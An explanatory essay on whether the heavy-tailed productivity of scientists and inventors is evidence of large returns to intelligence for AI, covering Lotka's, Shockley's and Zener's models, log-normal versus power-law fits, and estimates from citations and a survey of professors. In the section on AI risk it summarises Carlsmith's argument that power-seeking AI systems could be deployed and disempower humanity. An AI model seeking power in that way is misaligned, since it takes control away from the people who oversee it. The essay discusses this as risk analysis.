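# Heavy-tailed productivity among scientists and inventors as evidence of returns to intelligence

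## The argument and the terms it uses

Productivity in a profession is heavy-tailed when a few members produce a disproportionate share of its output. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this pattern among scientists and inventors as evidence about how much machines could discover. They reason that the best researchers discover far more than their colleagues despite having human brains and ordinary lifespans, so a system with greater research ability should discover far more still. Others expect much less from such a system, some because they think things other than ability would soon limit research, and some because they think extra intelligence stops being useful near the level of the best humans.

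In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws the inference for biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and credits these discoveries with more than half of its progress. He writes that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than random search. He also thinks many of them could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR, for example, for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a general editing tool. The successful projects were often small, and few people had thought them promising, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than money. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

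### Five claims

Between "the same few people keep making the discoveries" and "a better machine would multiply them" lie several steps. Written out, the argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Research output is very unequal.
2. The inequality reflects lasting differences between people more than luck or privilege.
3. Those differences are largely cognitive, so a machine could have more of what makes them.
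4. The relation between ability and output continues past the best humans.
5. One researcher's higher output raises the progress of the whole field.

The argument depends on output being very unequal. If the best chemist alive produced only a third more than the median chemist, the human record would contain no hint of steep returns to ability, although steep returns might still begin above the human range. How unequal output looks depends on how it is measured. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review of research on job and expert performance, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd observe that ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 can hardly produce a heavy tail, however much the films or people being rated differ. Counting papers has a related flaw, since a minor note and a breakthrough each count as one.

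A lottery makes identical players very unequal, but the winner has no trait that a machine could be built to have more of. If luck explains the output of the most productive scientists, the argument fails. If privilege explains it (an early post in a rich laboratory, a famous supervisor), their record is evidence about the returns to laboratories and supervisors. Daniel and Todd divide the causes of performance into traits of the person, outside circumstances, and luck, and they show that a heavy tail in total performance is not enough to identify which of these produced it. All the inequality may come from one cause. The tail could even come from multiplying many ordinary factors together, with no single factor being very unequal.

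Lasting differences between scientists may be in stubbornness, ambition or willingness to work seventy hours a week, rather than in thinking. A machine could easily match the long hours, but the gain would come from extra labour and would not be evidence of returns to intelligence. Much also depends on how broadly one defines "cognitive". Amodei uses "intelligence" for a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. This is broader than anything an IQ test measures, and it could include research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. If taste comes mostly from years inside one field, a system could be superb at reasoning and still lack what sets the best researchers apart.

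The claim that the relation continues past the best humans has two parts. The first is that minds can be better than ours. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, because artificial systems escape the constraints on the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second. These physical differences don't settle the second part, which is that better minds go on producing more. Any attentive adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence would win no more games. Whether research resembles that game is in dispute. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, conjectures that intelligence itself has an "optimality bound".

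Even if everything up to this point is true, the field may not move faster. Output credited to one person may displace output that others were about to produce. The field gains only the person's counterfactual contribution, meaning what would have been found later, or not at all, without them. The common appeal to Einstein is a claim about counterfactual contribution. Experiments and equipment may also limit the pace of progress, and if each advance takes more research effort than the last, the same extra output advances the field less than it would have a generation earlier.

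If one link in the argument fails, the record of human scientists no longer supports the conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Amodei, for example, also relies on speed and number. The system he has in mind runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

### Why the size of the effect matters to AI risk

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to examine the case that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He breaks the case into six premises: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant systems; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive; (4) some of these power-seeking systems are deployed and seek power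 with high-impact results; (5) their power-seeking grows until humans have lost control; and (6) that loss of control is an existential catastrophe.

The first premise concerns systems with what he calls advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks which, at an advanced level, confer significant power in today's world. His first example is scientific research, followed by engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. He concedes that the standard is imprecise, and that how much power a given level of performance confers can change a great deal with technology and society.

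Carlsmith's definition sets a threshold, but the danger is a matter of degree. A system slightly better than the best physicist passes the test. If the extra ability adds little, that system contributes roughly what another excellent physicist would, and governments and companies already employy many of those. If it makes a large difference, the system could open a technical lead, in weapons for example, that no group of human researchers could close. Carlsmith acknowledges that he erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening. Flat returns to research skill would not defeat his argument, since his list also includes hacking and persuasion, but they would remove one of the main ways intelligence could lead to power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ties his worries about civilization to the level of AI he described in the earlier essay, a system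 "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" across most relevant fields. How much worry that level warrants depends partly on what the extra intelligence can do.

### "Marginal returns to intelligence"

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" comes from Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is what one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists other factors that may limit progress: the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own rate), a lack of data, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Over longer periods, he thinks, intelligence finds ways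 around many of these limits, for instance by designing a faster kind of experiment.

Returns to intelligence are the extra research output that results from a given increase in cognitive ability, with other inputs fixed. Amodei's estimate for biology does not quite fit this definition, because he expects the tenfold gain from "a lot more talented, creative researchers", which increases the number of researchers as well as their talent.

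In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) turns "returns to intelligence" into something measurable. He models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and combines the results with a kind of average that depends on a parameter θ. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a huge gain on one task raises the whole average. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which the weakest inputs dominate. If two equally weighted inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their harmonic mean never rises above 2.

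In this model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. If the share is one third, machines that are 10 percent better make progress about 3 percent faster. For unlimited improvement at the tasks machines already do, the rate of progress grows by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and s is the machines' share of spending. With s = 1/3 and θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the factor is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Infinitely good machines would little more than double the pace. The picture changes if the machines also take over tasks that people now do: at 90 percent of those tasks, the upper limit becomes 225. Jones concludes that the breadth of what AI can do matters more than its brilliance at a few things.

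His model covers only the step from one researcher's output to the progress of the field. It takes the machines' productivity at each task as given, so it does not show how much greater cognitive ability would raise that productivity. The heavy tail among human researchers is supposed to provide evidence of that effect.

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, take a pessimistic view of the returns to intelligence for the economy as a whole. They argue that production needs physical inputs as well as intelligent direction, so these returns level off however fast AI improves. For example, better teaching materials help a school only until the teacher and the classroom become the limit. They acknowledge that the gains could continue if disembodied work could readily replace physical work. Their dispute with the optimists is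 largely about how easily one replaces the other.

### Distributions, spread and prediction

The normal distribution is the bell curve, and the standard deviation (SD) measures its spread. If career output in a profession were normally distributed, with an average of 20 papers and an SD of 5, about two thirds of members would write between 15 and 25 papers. About one in 740 would write more than 35, which is 3 SD above the average but less than twice the average.

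Forecasters also use SDs to measure how far a person's or an AI system's ability is from the median researcher's. Someone 1 SD above the median ranks above about 84 percent of colleagues, and someone 2 SD above, about 98 percent. The unit gives a position in a ranking but doesn't measure scientific output, such as papers or discoveries. Among ten million researchers, only about three would be expected to be more than 5 SD above the median, so a forecast that puts a machine at 8 SD extends the scale past any human who could be used to check it.

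In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation (SD) multiplies output by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount, as it would in a normal distribution. If the median is 20 papers and each SD doubles the number, people 1, 2 and 3 SD above the median write 40, 80 and 160 papers. This distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together.

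A power law is a distribution in which the share of cases above a value x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. With a power of −2, doubling x cuts that share to a quarter, so if one researcher in 100 writes more than 50 papers, one in 400 writes more than 100 and one in 10,000 writes more than 500.

Log-normal and power-law distributions are both heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up a disproportionate share of the total. The two can be very hard to tell apart. The table compares the two invented professions above with a power law with an exponent of about −4.35, chosen to match the log-normal case at one person in 100 and one in 1,000.

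| One person in … | Normal: writes more than | Log-normal: writes more than | Power law: writes more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 32 papers | 100 papers | 100 papers |
| 1,000 | 35 | 170 | 170 |
| 1 million | 44 | 540 | 830 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 1,280 | 4,080 |

A sample of a few thousand careers would barely distinguish the last two columns, but at one in a billion they differ by a factor of three. For this reason, Daniel and Todd warn against extending a fitted curve beyond the data. Their warning applies to the claim that output keeps rising past the best humans, because every point relevant to that claim lies outside the data.

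Neither high variance nor a heavy tail implies the other. If half the members of a profession write nothing and the other half write 40 papers each, the SD is 20 papers, the same as in the log-normal profession, but there is no tail. The top 1 percent write 2 percent of the papers, compared with about 5 percent in the log-normal case. Daniel and Todd illustrate the difference with people entering a room one by one. Each new tallest person is taller than the previous one by a centimetre or so, but the first billionaire may well enter before anyone worth half a billion.

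The last distinction is between ex-post output, which is what people turned out to produce, and ex-ante output, which is what one could have predicted they would produce. If 1,000 people each buy one ticket in a lottery with a single $1,000 prize, one of them ends up with all the money, but before the draw each ticket's expected winnings were $1.

Daniel and Todd apply the same reasoning to ability. Suppose output is ability times luck, and the two are independent. If we know a person's ability, their expected output is that ability times average luck, so predictions are only as unequal as ability. Suppose also that ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and an SD of 0.15, while luck is log-normal, averages 20 papers and doubles with each SD. About one researcher in 250 will finish with more than 100 papers, but a researcher whose ability is 3 SD above the mean should expect 29.

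## How unequal the output of scientists and inventors is

Among physicists with long careers, the most prolific 1 percent write about 4 percent of the papers. Among scientists who publish in *Nature*, the top 1 percent write about 14 percent of the papers there. Both figures appear in tables that Daniel and Todd compiled, and a gap of this kind is typical of the literature. Estimates of inequality in science depend on the output being counted and at least as much on which scientists are included.

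### Papers

The oldest well-known count is by the American statistician Alfred Lotka. *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Lotka, 1926) counted publications by the 6,891 authors whose names began with A or B in the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916. It also counted contributions in Felix Auerbach's historical tables of physics, which stopped at 1900 and listed only outstanding work, so they took some account of quality. Lotka credited each joint publication to its senior author alone.

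In both sources the number of people with n contributions was about 1/n² of the number with one. If this inverse-square law held exactly, 61 percent of authors would make one contribution, 15 percent two, 7 percent three and 0.6 percent ten. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) puts the share of single contributors at about 60 percent.

Lotka found the law by plotting the number of authors against the number of contributions on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line to the points. The slope was 2.02 for the physicists and 1.89 for the chemists, but he used only the first 17 points for the physicists and the first 30 for the chemists. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, criticise him for cutting off so much of the right-hand end, where the most prolific authors are, so the law rests mainly on people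 who wrote little. Bensman and Smolinsky add that later statisticians found straight-line fits on logarithmic plots to be an unreliable way of identifying a power law.

The exponent of 2 in Lotka's law applies to the share of authors with exactly n papers. The share with at least n papers falls only as 1/n, which is a power law with exponent 1 in the sense defined earlier. Taken literally, the law implies that papers per author have no finite average, because the average keeps rising as larger samples include more prolific authors. Among 10,000 authors, we would expect one to have about 6,000 papers. The law is more reasonable if we assume that nobody can write more than 500, in which case the top 1 percent write about a third of all papers.

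The same problem affects a rule that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963. Price's rule is that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors, so ten authors write half the papers in a field of 100, and a hundred do in a field of 10,000. According to *A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015), the rule follows from Lotka's law, but this is true only if the most prolific author's output can grow along with the field. If no author can write more than 500 papers, about 360 of the 10,000 authors write half the papers, not 100.

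Lotka's chemists also included anyone who published once and then left research. Much of the inequality he measured is between people with a research career and people without one, so we can learn little from it about what separates a great chemist from an average one.

The physicist William Shockley studied publication rates among people employed by research laboratories. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He pointed out that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute. The publication rates were roughly log-normal, which he attributed to several factors multiplying together.

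*An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) presents a distribution of papers over four years as typical of such laboratories. More than a third of the staff published nothing, and a very small fraction wrote a large part of the total. A log-normal distribution has no zeros, so it can only describe the underlying rate at which people publish. Someone who averages one paper a decade will usually have none in a four-year period, and someone whose paper is still in press when the period ends may have none either.

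### From spread to share

A fifty-fold range and a 4 percent share are hard to compare directly, but if output is log-normally distributed, both can be converted to σ, the standard deviation (SD) of the natural logarithm of output. Each increase of one SD in log output multiplies output by e^σ.

To find the share of output that belongs to the top 1 percent, weight each person by how much they produce. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the bell curve up by σ standard deviations and leaves its shape unchanged. The top 1 percent of people begin 2.326 SD above the original centre, which is only 2.326 − σ above the new one. Their share of the total is therefore

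Φ(σ − 2.326)

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The researcher at the 90th percentile is 2.563 SD above the researcher at the 10th, so the ratio of their outputs is e^(2.563σ).

| σ | 90th percentile ÷ 10th percentile | Share of the top 1 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 1 | 13 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 47 | 20% |
| 2 | 168 | 37% |

Shockley's fifty-fold range fits a σ of about 1 if it compares people 2 SD above the median with people 2 SD below it. Output in such a laboratory would be very unequal, but the top 1 percent of researchers would still write only about a tenth of the papers.

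For a power law with exponent a, the top 1 percent produce a share of the total equal to 0.01^(1 − 1/a). This is because the average among people above any threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold. The threshold for the top 1 percent is 0.01^(−1/a) times the minimum, so their average is larger than the overall average by the same factor. At a = 2 the factor is ten, so the top 1 percent produce 10 percent of the total. At a = 3 they produce about 5 percent. At a = 1, Lotka's case, the formula gives 100 percent, which is another sign that the law can't hold without a ceiling on output.

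### Citations

Citations roughly measure how much other scientists used a piece of work, so they suit the argument about AI better than paper counts do. Daniel and Todd's main figures use a model that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the careers of 2,887 physicists. The sample included only physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. Sinatra and colleagues counted the citations each paper received in the ten years after publication.

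In this model, a scientist's total citations depend on the number of papers, a personal factor and luck, all of them log-normal. Daniel and Todd simulated 100 groups of a million such scientists. On average, the most cited 1 percent received 7.2 percent of the citations, and the most prolific 1 percent wrote 4.0 percent of the papers. These shares correspond to σ of about 0.87 and 0.57, respectively. They come from the fitted curves, not from a tally of the 2,887 physicists, so they would not reflect a real tail heavier than log-normal.

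Daniel and Todd compare these numbers with ordinary work. In jobs of medium complexity, such as cooking, output follows a bell curve, and by their figures the top 1 percent of workers produce 3.7 percent of it. This is close to the 4.0 percent for papers, so they conclude that the practical difference between thin and heavy tails can be modest.

But the 3.7 percent must be a mistake. Their own tables put the worker at the 99th percentile at 1.7 times the median, and the best worker in 10,000 at only 2.2 times. If nearly everyone in the top 1 percent produces between 1.7 and 2.2 times the average, the group's share of output should be roughly 1.7 to 2.2 percent. The SD they report, 32 percent of the mean, gives a share of about 1.9 percent, almost exactly half the printed figure. The share of papers written by the best 1 percent of career physicists is therefore about twice the share of cooking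 done by the best 1 percent of cooks, and the physicists' share of citations is nearly four times the cooks' share.

Other samples are much more unequal. Among scientists with at least the equivalent of one single-authored paper in *Nature* between 1958 and 2008, the top 1 percent wrote 14 percent of the papers, with credit split among coauthors. In a similar group with roughly above-average citations, the top 1 percent got 26 percent of the citations. These figures come from fitted power laws with exponents of about 1.7 and 1.4. Daniel and Todd suspect that more heavily selected groups tend to have heavier tails, but they don't know how general this is and warn against comparing different populations directly. A scientist with one *Nature* paper may have fifty elsewhere, and would look nearly unproductive in a count restricted to *Nature*.

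### Patents and commercial value

The obvious measure of an inventor's output is the number of patents, which Shockley counted alongside papers. Like paper counts, though, patent counts don't reflect importance, so a patent for a slightly better hinge counts as much as one for the transistor.

An inventor's contribution is the number of patents times their average value, and average value can easily matter more. Suppose that the number is log-normal with σ = 0.6, about the same as for the physicists' papers, and that average value is independently log-normal with σ = 1.5. The top 1 percent of inventors by number of patents then hold 4 percent of the patents. Total value has a σ of √(0.6² + 1.5²), or about 1.6, so the top 1 percent by total value account for 24 percent of it. Judged only by patent counts, inventors would seem about as unequal as career physicists.

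Commercial value is very unequal among startups. Daniel and Todd report that the top 1 percent of companies funded by Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young technology companies, made up more than 80 percent of the group's total market value. About three quarters of startup founders ended up with nothing. A startup's success depends on its team, timing and market as well as its idea, and a company that wins a market may be worth a hundred times as much as a rival with a nearly identical product. I would therefore not infer much about inventive ability from these figures, and neither should a forecaster.

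### Output from the same resources

All these counts measure output, and some scientists produce more because they have more money and time. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) try to estimate how much researchers produce from given inputs, without counting papers.

To illustrate their idea, suppose each unit of a factory's input yields α units of product, which sell at price p. An extra unit of input then brings in pα, so that is the most the owner will pay for it. Anyone who knows the price and the owner's highest offer can work out α without seeing the factory's output. The method requires that extra inputs become more and more expensive on the ordinary market. Otherwise the owner would never offer more than the market price, whatever α was.

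Professors don't sell discoveries, but they do care about making them, and they can trade salary for resources. Bertolotti and colleagues model a researcher's output as

Y = α B^γ R^(1 − γ)

where B is funding, R is research time and γ is how much the work depends on funding. It comes out highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences. The remaining term, α, is the researcher's productivity. A professor with twice the α produces twice as much from the same money and hours.

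The data come from a survey of professors at about 150 large American research institutions. The survey team emailed 131,672 people, and 4,003 of those who replied were professors who did research and drew a salary. Each considered up to four offers lasting five years: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, or 20 extra hours of duties a month. For each offer, they named the lowest salary they would accept. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

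Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile is estimated to be about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Comparing professors in narrower fields and adjusting for other differences between them reduces the ratio to about 29. Among manufacturing firms, the corresponding ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5.

If productivity is log-normal, a ratio of 29 between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a σ of ln 29 / 2.563, or about 1.3, and the top 1 percent account for about 16 percent of the total. A ratio of 52 implies a σ of about 1.5 and a share of 22 percent. Bertolotti and colleagues also examine the top 20 percent and the top 1 percent separately, and both seem to follow power laws with exponents of about 2 to 3.

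Differences in productivity explain 46 percent of the inequality in output, measured as the variance of its logarithm. The rest comes from differences in funding, time and how much each person's work depends on funding. A professor's output is therefore a poor guide to how well they would do with someone else's budget, even on estimates that make researchers look extremely unequal. The estimates also imply that redistributing existing funding and duties could raise total output by about 160 percent.

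Publication and citation counts support these estimates. Professors with a higher estimated α publish more and get more citations. After adjusting for field, professors at the 90th percentile have 56 times as many citations as those at the 10th, which is close to the ratio for productivity. The equivalent citation ratio is only about 9 among Sinatra's career physicists, a much narrower group who had to have published steadily for 20 years to be included.

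But the survey measures professors' beliefs about their future productivity, as revealed by hypothetical choices. Professors who overrate their own work will offer too much salary for funding and appear exceptionally productive. Those who care more about research than about money may also look productive, because the model accounts for differences in preferences only through a single index built from the survey answers. Random error also widens the spread. If error alone contributed an SD of 0.8 to the logarithm of α, the true σ would be √(1.31² − 0.8²), or 1.04, and the ratio of 29 would shrink to about 14.

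For reasons like these, the researchers describe their results as plausible upper bounds on how much productivity varies. They also say they can't separate a person's fixed ability from advantages accumulated over a career. The figure of 29 is therefore a generous estimate of how much researchers with equal resources differ in productivity, and an even more generous one of how much they differ in talent.

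### Log-normal or power law

The exponents of 2 to 3 don't establish that productivity follows a power law at the top, because a log-normal distribution would produce nearly the same result.

A power law is a straight line on a plot of the share of people above each level of output against that level, with both axes logarithmic. A log-normal curve bends downward, but only slowly when σ is large. With σ = 1.3, its slope matches an exponent of about 1.3 at the top 10 percent, 2.0 at the top 1 percent and 2.6 at the top 0.1 percent. In a survey of 4,003 people, the top 1 percent is 40 people and the top 0.1 percent is four. A straight line through those 40 points would have a slope between 2 and 3 and would look like a good fit.

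The best recent large sample favours a log-normal distribution. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, collected the publication lists of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship and had together published 2.4 million articles. A log-normal curve with σ = 0.75 and a median of 68 articles fitted the researchers' totals much better than a power law, and better than every other distribution the team tried. The team also generated 10,000 artificial samples from the fitted curve and measured how much each differed from its own best log-normal fit. About 46 percent differed more than the real data did, so the real totals are consistent with a log-normal distribution.

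The sample doesn't represent scientists in general. The fellowship rewards sustained, high-quality output, and Frota and colleagues kept only people with at least ten articles and ten years of publishing, which excludes Lotka's typical chemist, who had one paper. The researchers also mention earlier work that found departures from the log-normal at the very top. Some of the spread comes from differences between fields rather than individuals, since the median is 126 articles in the health sciences and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts.

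Even with nearly 27,000 careers, the most prolific people would barely help distinguish a log-normal from a power law. A power law that agrees with the fitted log-normal at one researcher in 100 and one in 1,000 predicts about 1,600 articles for the most prolific person in the sample, while the log-normal predicts about 1,300. One unusually busy career, or one large research group that puts its leader's name on everything, could account for the difference.

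The choice of curve matters a great deal far beyond the sample. Suppose that a researcher's position in the ranking reflects ability, and extend both curves to a researcher 8 SD above the median. On the log-normal, every SD multiplies output by about 2.1, so this researcher writes about 400 times as many articles as the median fellow. On the power law, each further SD multiplies output by more than the last. The step from 7 to 8 SD multiplies it by almost 7, and output reaches about 11,000 times the median. Both numbers are absurd as predictions of how many articles anyone could write, but a forecaster who extends the human curve to a superhuman researcher has to choose one of these curves or justify another.

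## How modest differences in ability can multiply into large differences in output

To explain why some laboratory staff published fifty times as fast as others, Shockley suggested that publishing a paper takes several different abilities, and that these multiply. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, reproduces his list of what a researcher must be able to do:

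1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. find the determination to submit the paper
8. persist with whatever changes the journal wants

Suppose a researcher clears eight hurdles with probabilities p₁ to p₈. The share of their projects that end in a published paper is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at every hurdle publishes about 26 times as much (1.5^8) as someone average at all of them. If output depended on the sum of the eight abilities instead, the same person would publish only 1.5 times as much.

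The product is roughly log-normal if the abilities vary independently. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

log output = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₈

A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, because a person's high values usually offset some of their low ones.

Shockley's fifty-fold range fits a σ (the SD of log output) of about 1. If output is the product of eight independent and equally variable abilities, each needs a σ of 1/√8, or 0.35, to produce that spread. A person 1 SD above the median in one ability is then about 42 percent better at it than the median person. A researcher 3 SD above the median in log output produces 20 times as much as the median researcher. If output were instead the sum of these abilities, a researcher 3 SD above average would produce only about 40 percent more than average.

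On these assumptions, only about one person in 16 million is 50 percent better than the median at all eight factors, but about one in 1,700 reaches the same 26-fold output through an uneven mix of strengths. The mix can't include a serious weakness, since a value near zero for any factor makes the whole product small. The blog post concludes that brilliant ideas do not make up for terrible writing. It also points out that two of the eight factors are about facing rejection, which has little to do with intelligence in the usual sense.

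Readers of the post objected that collaborators can supply what a researcher lacks. Two people could each be twice as good as the median researcher at four of the eight abilities and half as good at the other four, with opposite strengths. Alone, each would produce as much as the median researcher. If each did only what they were good at, and handing work over took no time or effort, the pair would produce 256 times as much as the median researcher. Real teams fall far short, but they capture some of the gain, so it is fairer to compare a machine with a well-chosen team. Other readers noted that cumulative advantage could produce the same skewed distribution, so the shape of the curve doesn't confirm Shockley's explanation.

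### Factors with an upper limit

This multiplication has a limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. If the average researcher clears each of eight hurdles two times in three, a researcher who is 50 percent better at each one never fails and produces about 26 times the average. No mind could produce more than that from the same number of projects, though it could start more projects.

In his 1968 analysis of laboratory papers, Zener assumed that each factor has a maximum and that every value between zero and that maximum is equally common. The average value of a factor is then half its maximum, so when n independent factors are multiplied, the highest possible output is 2^n times the average. With three factors, nobody can produce more than eight times the average.

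Zener's formula with three factors fitted Shockley's figures for Los Alamos, where 161 men had written 258 papers in four years. Zener was pleased that the number was three, because he had told students for years that research takes curiosity, an ability to learn and intellectual vigour. The average of 1.6 papers per man puts the ceiling at about 13 papers, and the formula implies that about five of the men were above half of that. This strongly supports the view that the best humans are close to the limit, because a perfect researcher at Los Alamos would have written less than twice as many papers as any of those five. However, the count doesn't show how much better the perfect researcher's papers would have been.

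Zener (1970), in *Statistical Theories of Success*, applied the model to Lotka's 6,891 chemists. He counted only the papers after each author's first, since everyone in the index had at least one. The average was 2.32 papers and the highest was 345, or 149 times the average. That ratio lies between 2^7 and 2^8, so Zener chose eight factors, which set a ceiling of about 600 papers. His curve fits the data well over most of the range. A log-normal or a power law that fits the less prolific authors predicts too many papers for the more prolific ones.

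The model fits the most prolific chemist poorly, though. By Zener's formula, the top author among 6,891 should have about 150 additional papers. This chemist had 345, and a total that high should turn up in fewer than one such sample in a thousand. The choice of eight factors depends on this chemist, since Zener's rule would have given six if the total had been 140. A log-normal curve without a ceiling also worked well for the Brazilian fellowship holders whom Frota and colleagues studied.

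Zener thought only three of the chemists' eight factors were personal. He assigned four to the environment because a sample of clinical chemists from many workplaces had needed seven factors, while Los Alamos, a single workplace, had needed three. He suggested that these four were time for research, facilities, technical help and stimulating colleagues. The eighth was how far a chemist's interests overlapped with the fields that *Chemical Abstracts* covered. These labels are guesses. But if roughly half the factors are environmental, much of the inequality among Lotka's chemists did not come from differences in ability, and greater intelligence alone would not get a researcher a better laboratory.

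Some limits apply to any mind, including an AI: neither its overlap with a field nor its chance of clearing a hurdle can exceed 100%. But Zener drew his limits on the personal factors from psychological research suggesting that the best people at basic mental tasks are not far above average. He thought large differences appear only in work that combines many such tasks. In his model, if a job needs 20 independent abilities, someone in the upper half on all of them would average 1.5^20, or about 3,300, times the ordinary output, and about one person in a million would qualify. (Zener prints 2,800 times and one in two million.) A limit that comes from human memory or attention need not apply to a machine, so a human distribution that bends downwards at the top is weak evidence of a ceiling for machines.

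### Improving one factor or all of them

In Shockley's eight-factor model without limits, a machine twice as good as the median researcher at all eight factors produces 2^8, or 256, times as much. If it is twice as good at four and no better at the rest, it produces 16 times as much. If it is twice as good at only one, it produces twice as much, and would still do so if research depended on thirty factors and human output were far more unequal. Adding factors makes the tail heavier without increasing the effect of any one of them. A heavy tail therefore does not show steep returns to any single factor, including intelligence.

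Forecasts that measure machines in SDs can be ambiguous, because "8 SD above the median" could refer to one ability, overall output or every ability at once. The table uses the eight independent abilities from above, with a total σ of 1.

| Distance above the median | In one ability | In overall output | In all eight abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 SD | 1.4 times the output | 2.7 times | 17 times |
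| 3 SD | 2.9 | 20 | 4,800 |
| 8 SD | 17 | 3,000 | 7 billion |

All nine numbers come from the same human distribution. The 7 billion figure is absurd, and nobody has ever been even 3 SD above the median in eight independent abilities. But if the model is right, a forecaster who applies the 3,000 figure to a machine that is better only at reasoning overstates the gain by a factor of nearly 200.

In the product model, improving a machine a thousandfold in just one factor multiplies its output by a thousand, whereas in Jones's model the weakest inputs would hold back most of that gain. The essay *Leaky Pipelines*, which also works through Shockley's 26-fold case, warns that once several stages improve, the remaining ones become a severe bottleneck. This follows if factors have upper limits, or if the unimproved stages take time that the others can't save, but not from a pure product, in which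 doubling any factor doubles output whatever the others are.

Gains from automation may also arrive late. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of automation in ordinary jobs, shows that the payoff from automating one step depends on whether the AI system can take on the neighbouring steps in the same block. Suppose a system does eight consecutive steps without anyone checking in between. At 80 percent reliability per step, it completes the whole chain 17 percent of the time. That rises to 43 percent at 90 percent reliability and 92 percent at 99 percent reliability. An employer might therefore see almost no benefit for years and then a large one from a seemingly small improvement.

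The one-factor calculation may understate the returns to intelligence, because intelligence may affect several of the eight factors. A person who reasons better may choose better problems, solve them faster, notice more in the results and write more clearly. If general ability makes someone 20 percent better at five of the eight, their output rises by 1.2^5, or about 2.5 times. If it raises all eight together, a total σ of 1 requires a σ of only 0.125 in each ability. The one researcher in 1,700 with 26 times the median output would then be 50 percent better at everything, instead of having a lucky mix of strengths. A machine with the same all-round advantage would match that researcher, and one that was 100 percent better at everything would reach 256 times the median.

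The distribution of output can't show whether the underlying abilities are independent or correlated, since both produce the same log-normal curve. If each ability has an upper limit, correlation weakens the case for superhuman output. Zener calculated that two perfectly correlated factors behave like about 1.59 independent ones. By the same reasoning, eight perfectly correlated factors limit output to nine times the average, compared with 256 times if they are independent. In the correlated case, about 8 percent of researchers would already produce more than half the maximum.

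A correlation between abilities in humans need not hold for machines. People who are good at one mental task may be good at others because a healthy brain or a good education helps with all of them. A machine can write very well and still be poor at recognising which results are worthwhile, so improving one of its abilities may not improve the others.

### Why pay and prizes exaggerate differences in skill

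Small differences in ability can produce much larger differences in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect in 1981. If a million people will each pay 50 cents more for a slightly better piano recording, the better pianist is worth $500,000 more than the runner-up. A piano teacher with the same slight advantage and 30 pupils can charge $15 more in total. Adler (2005) writes in *Stardom and Talent* that economists still disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. By Adler's account, Rosen held that stars are more talented than their rivals, but that the gap in success is far greater than the gap in talent.

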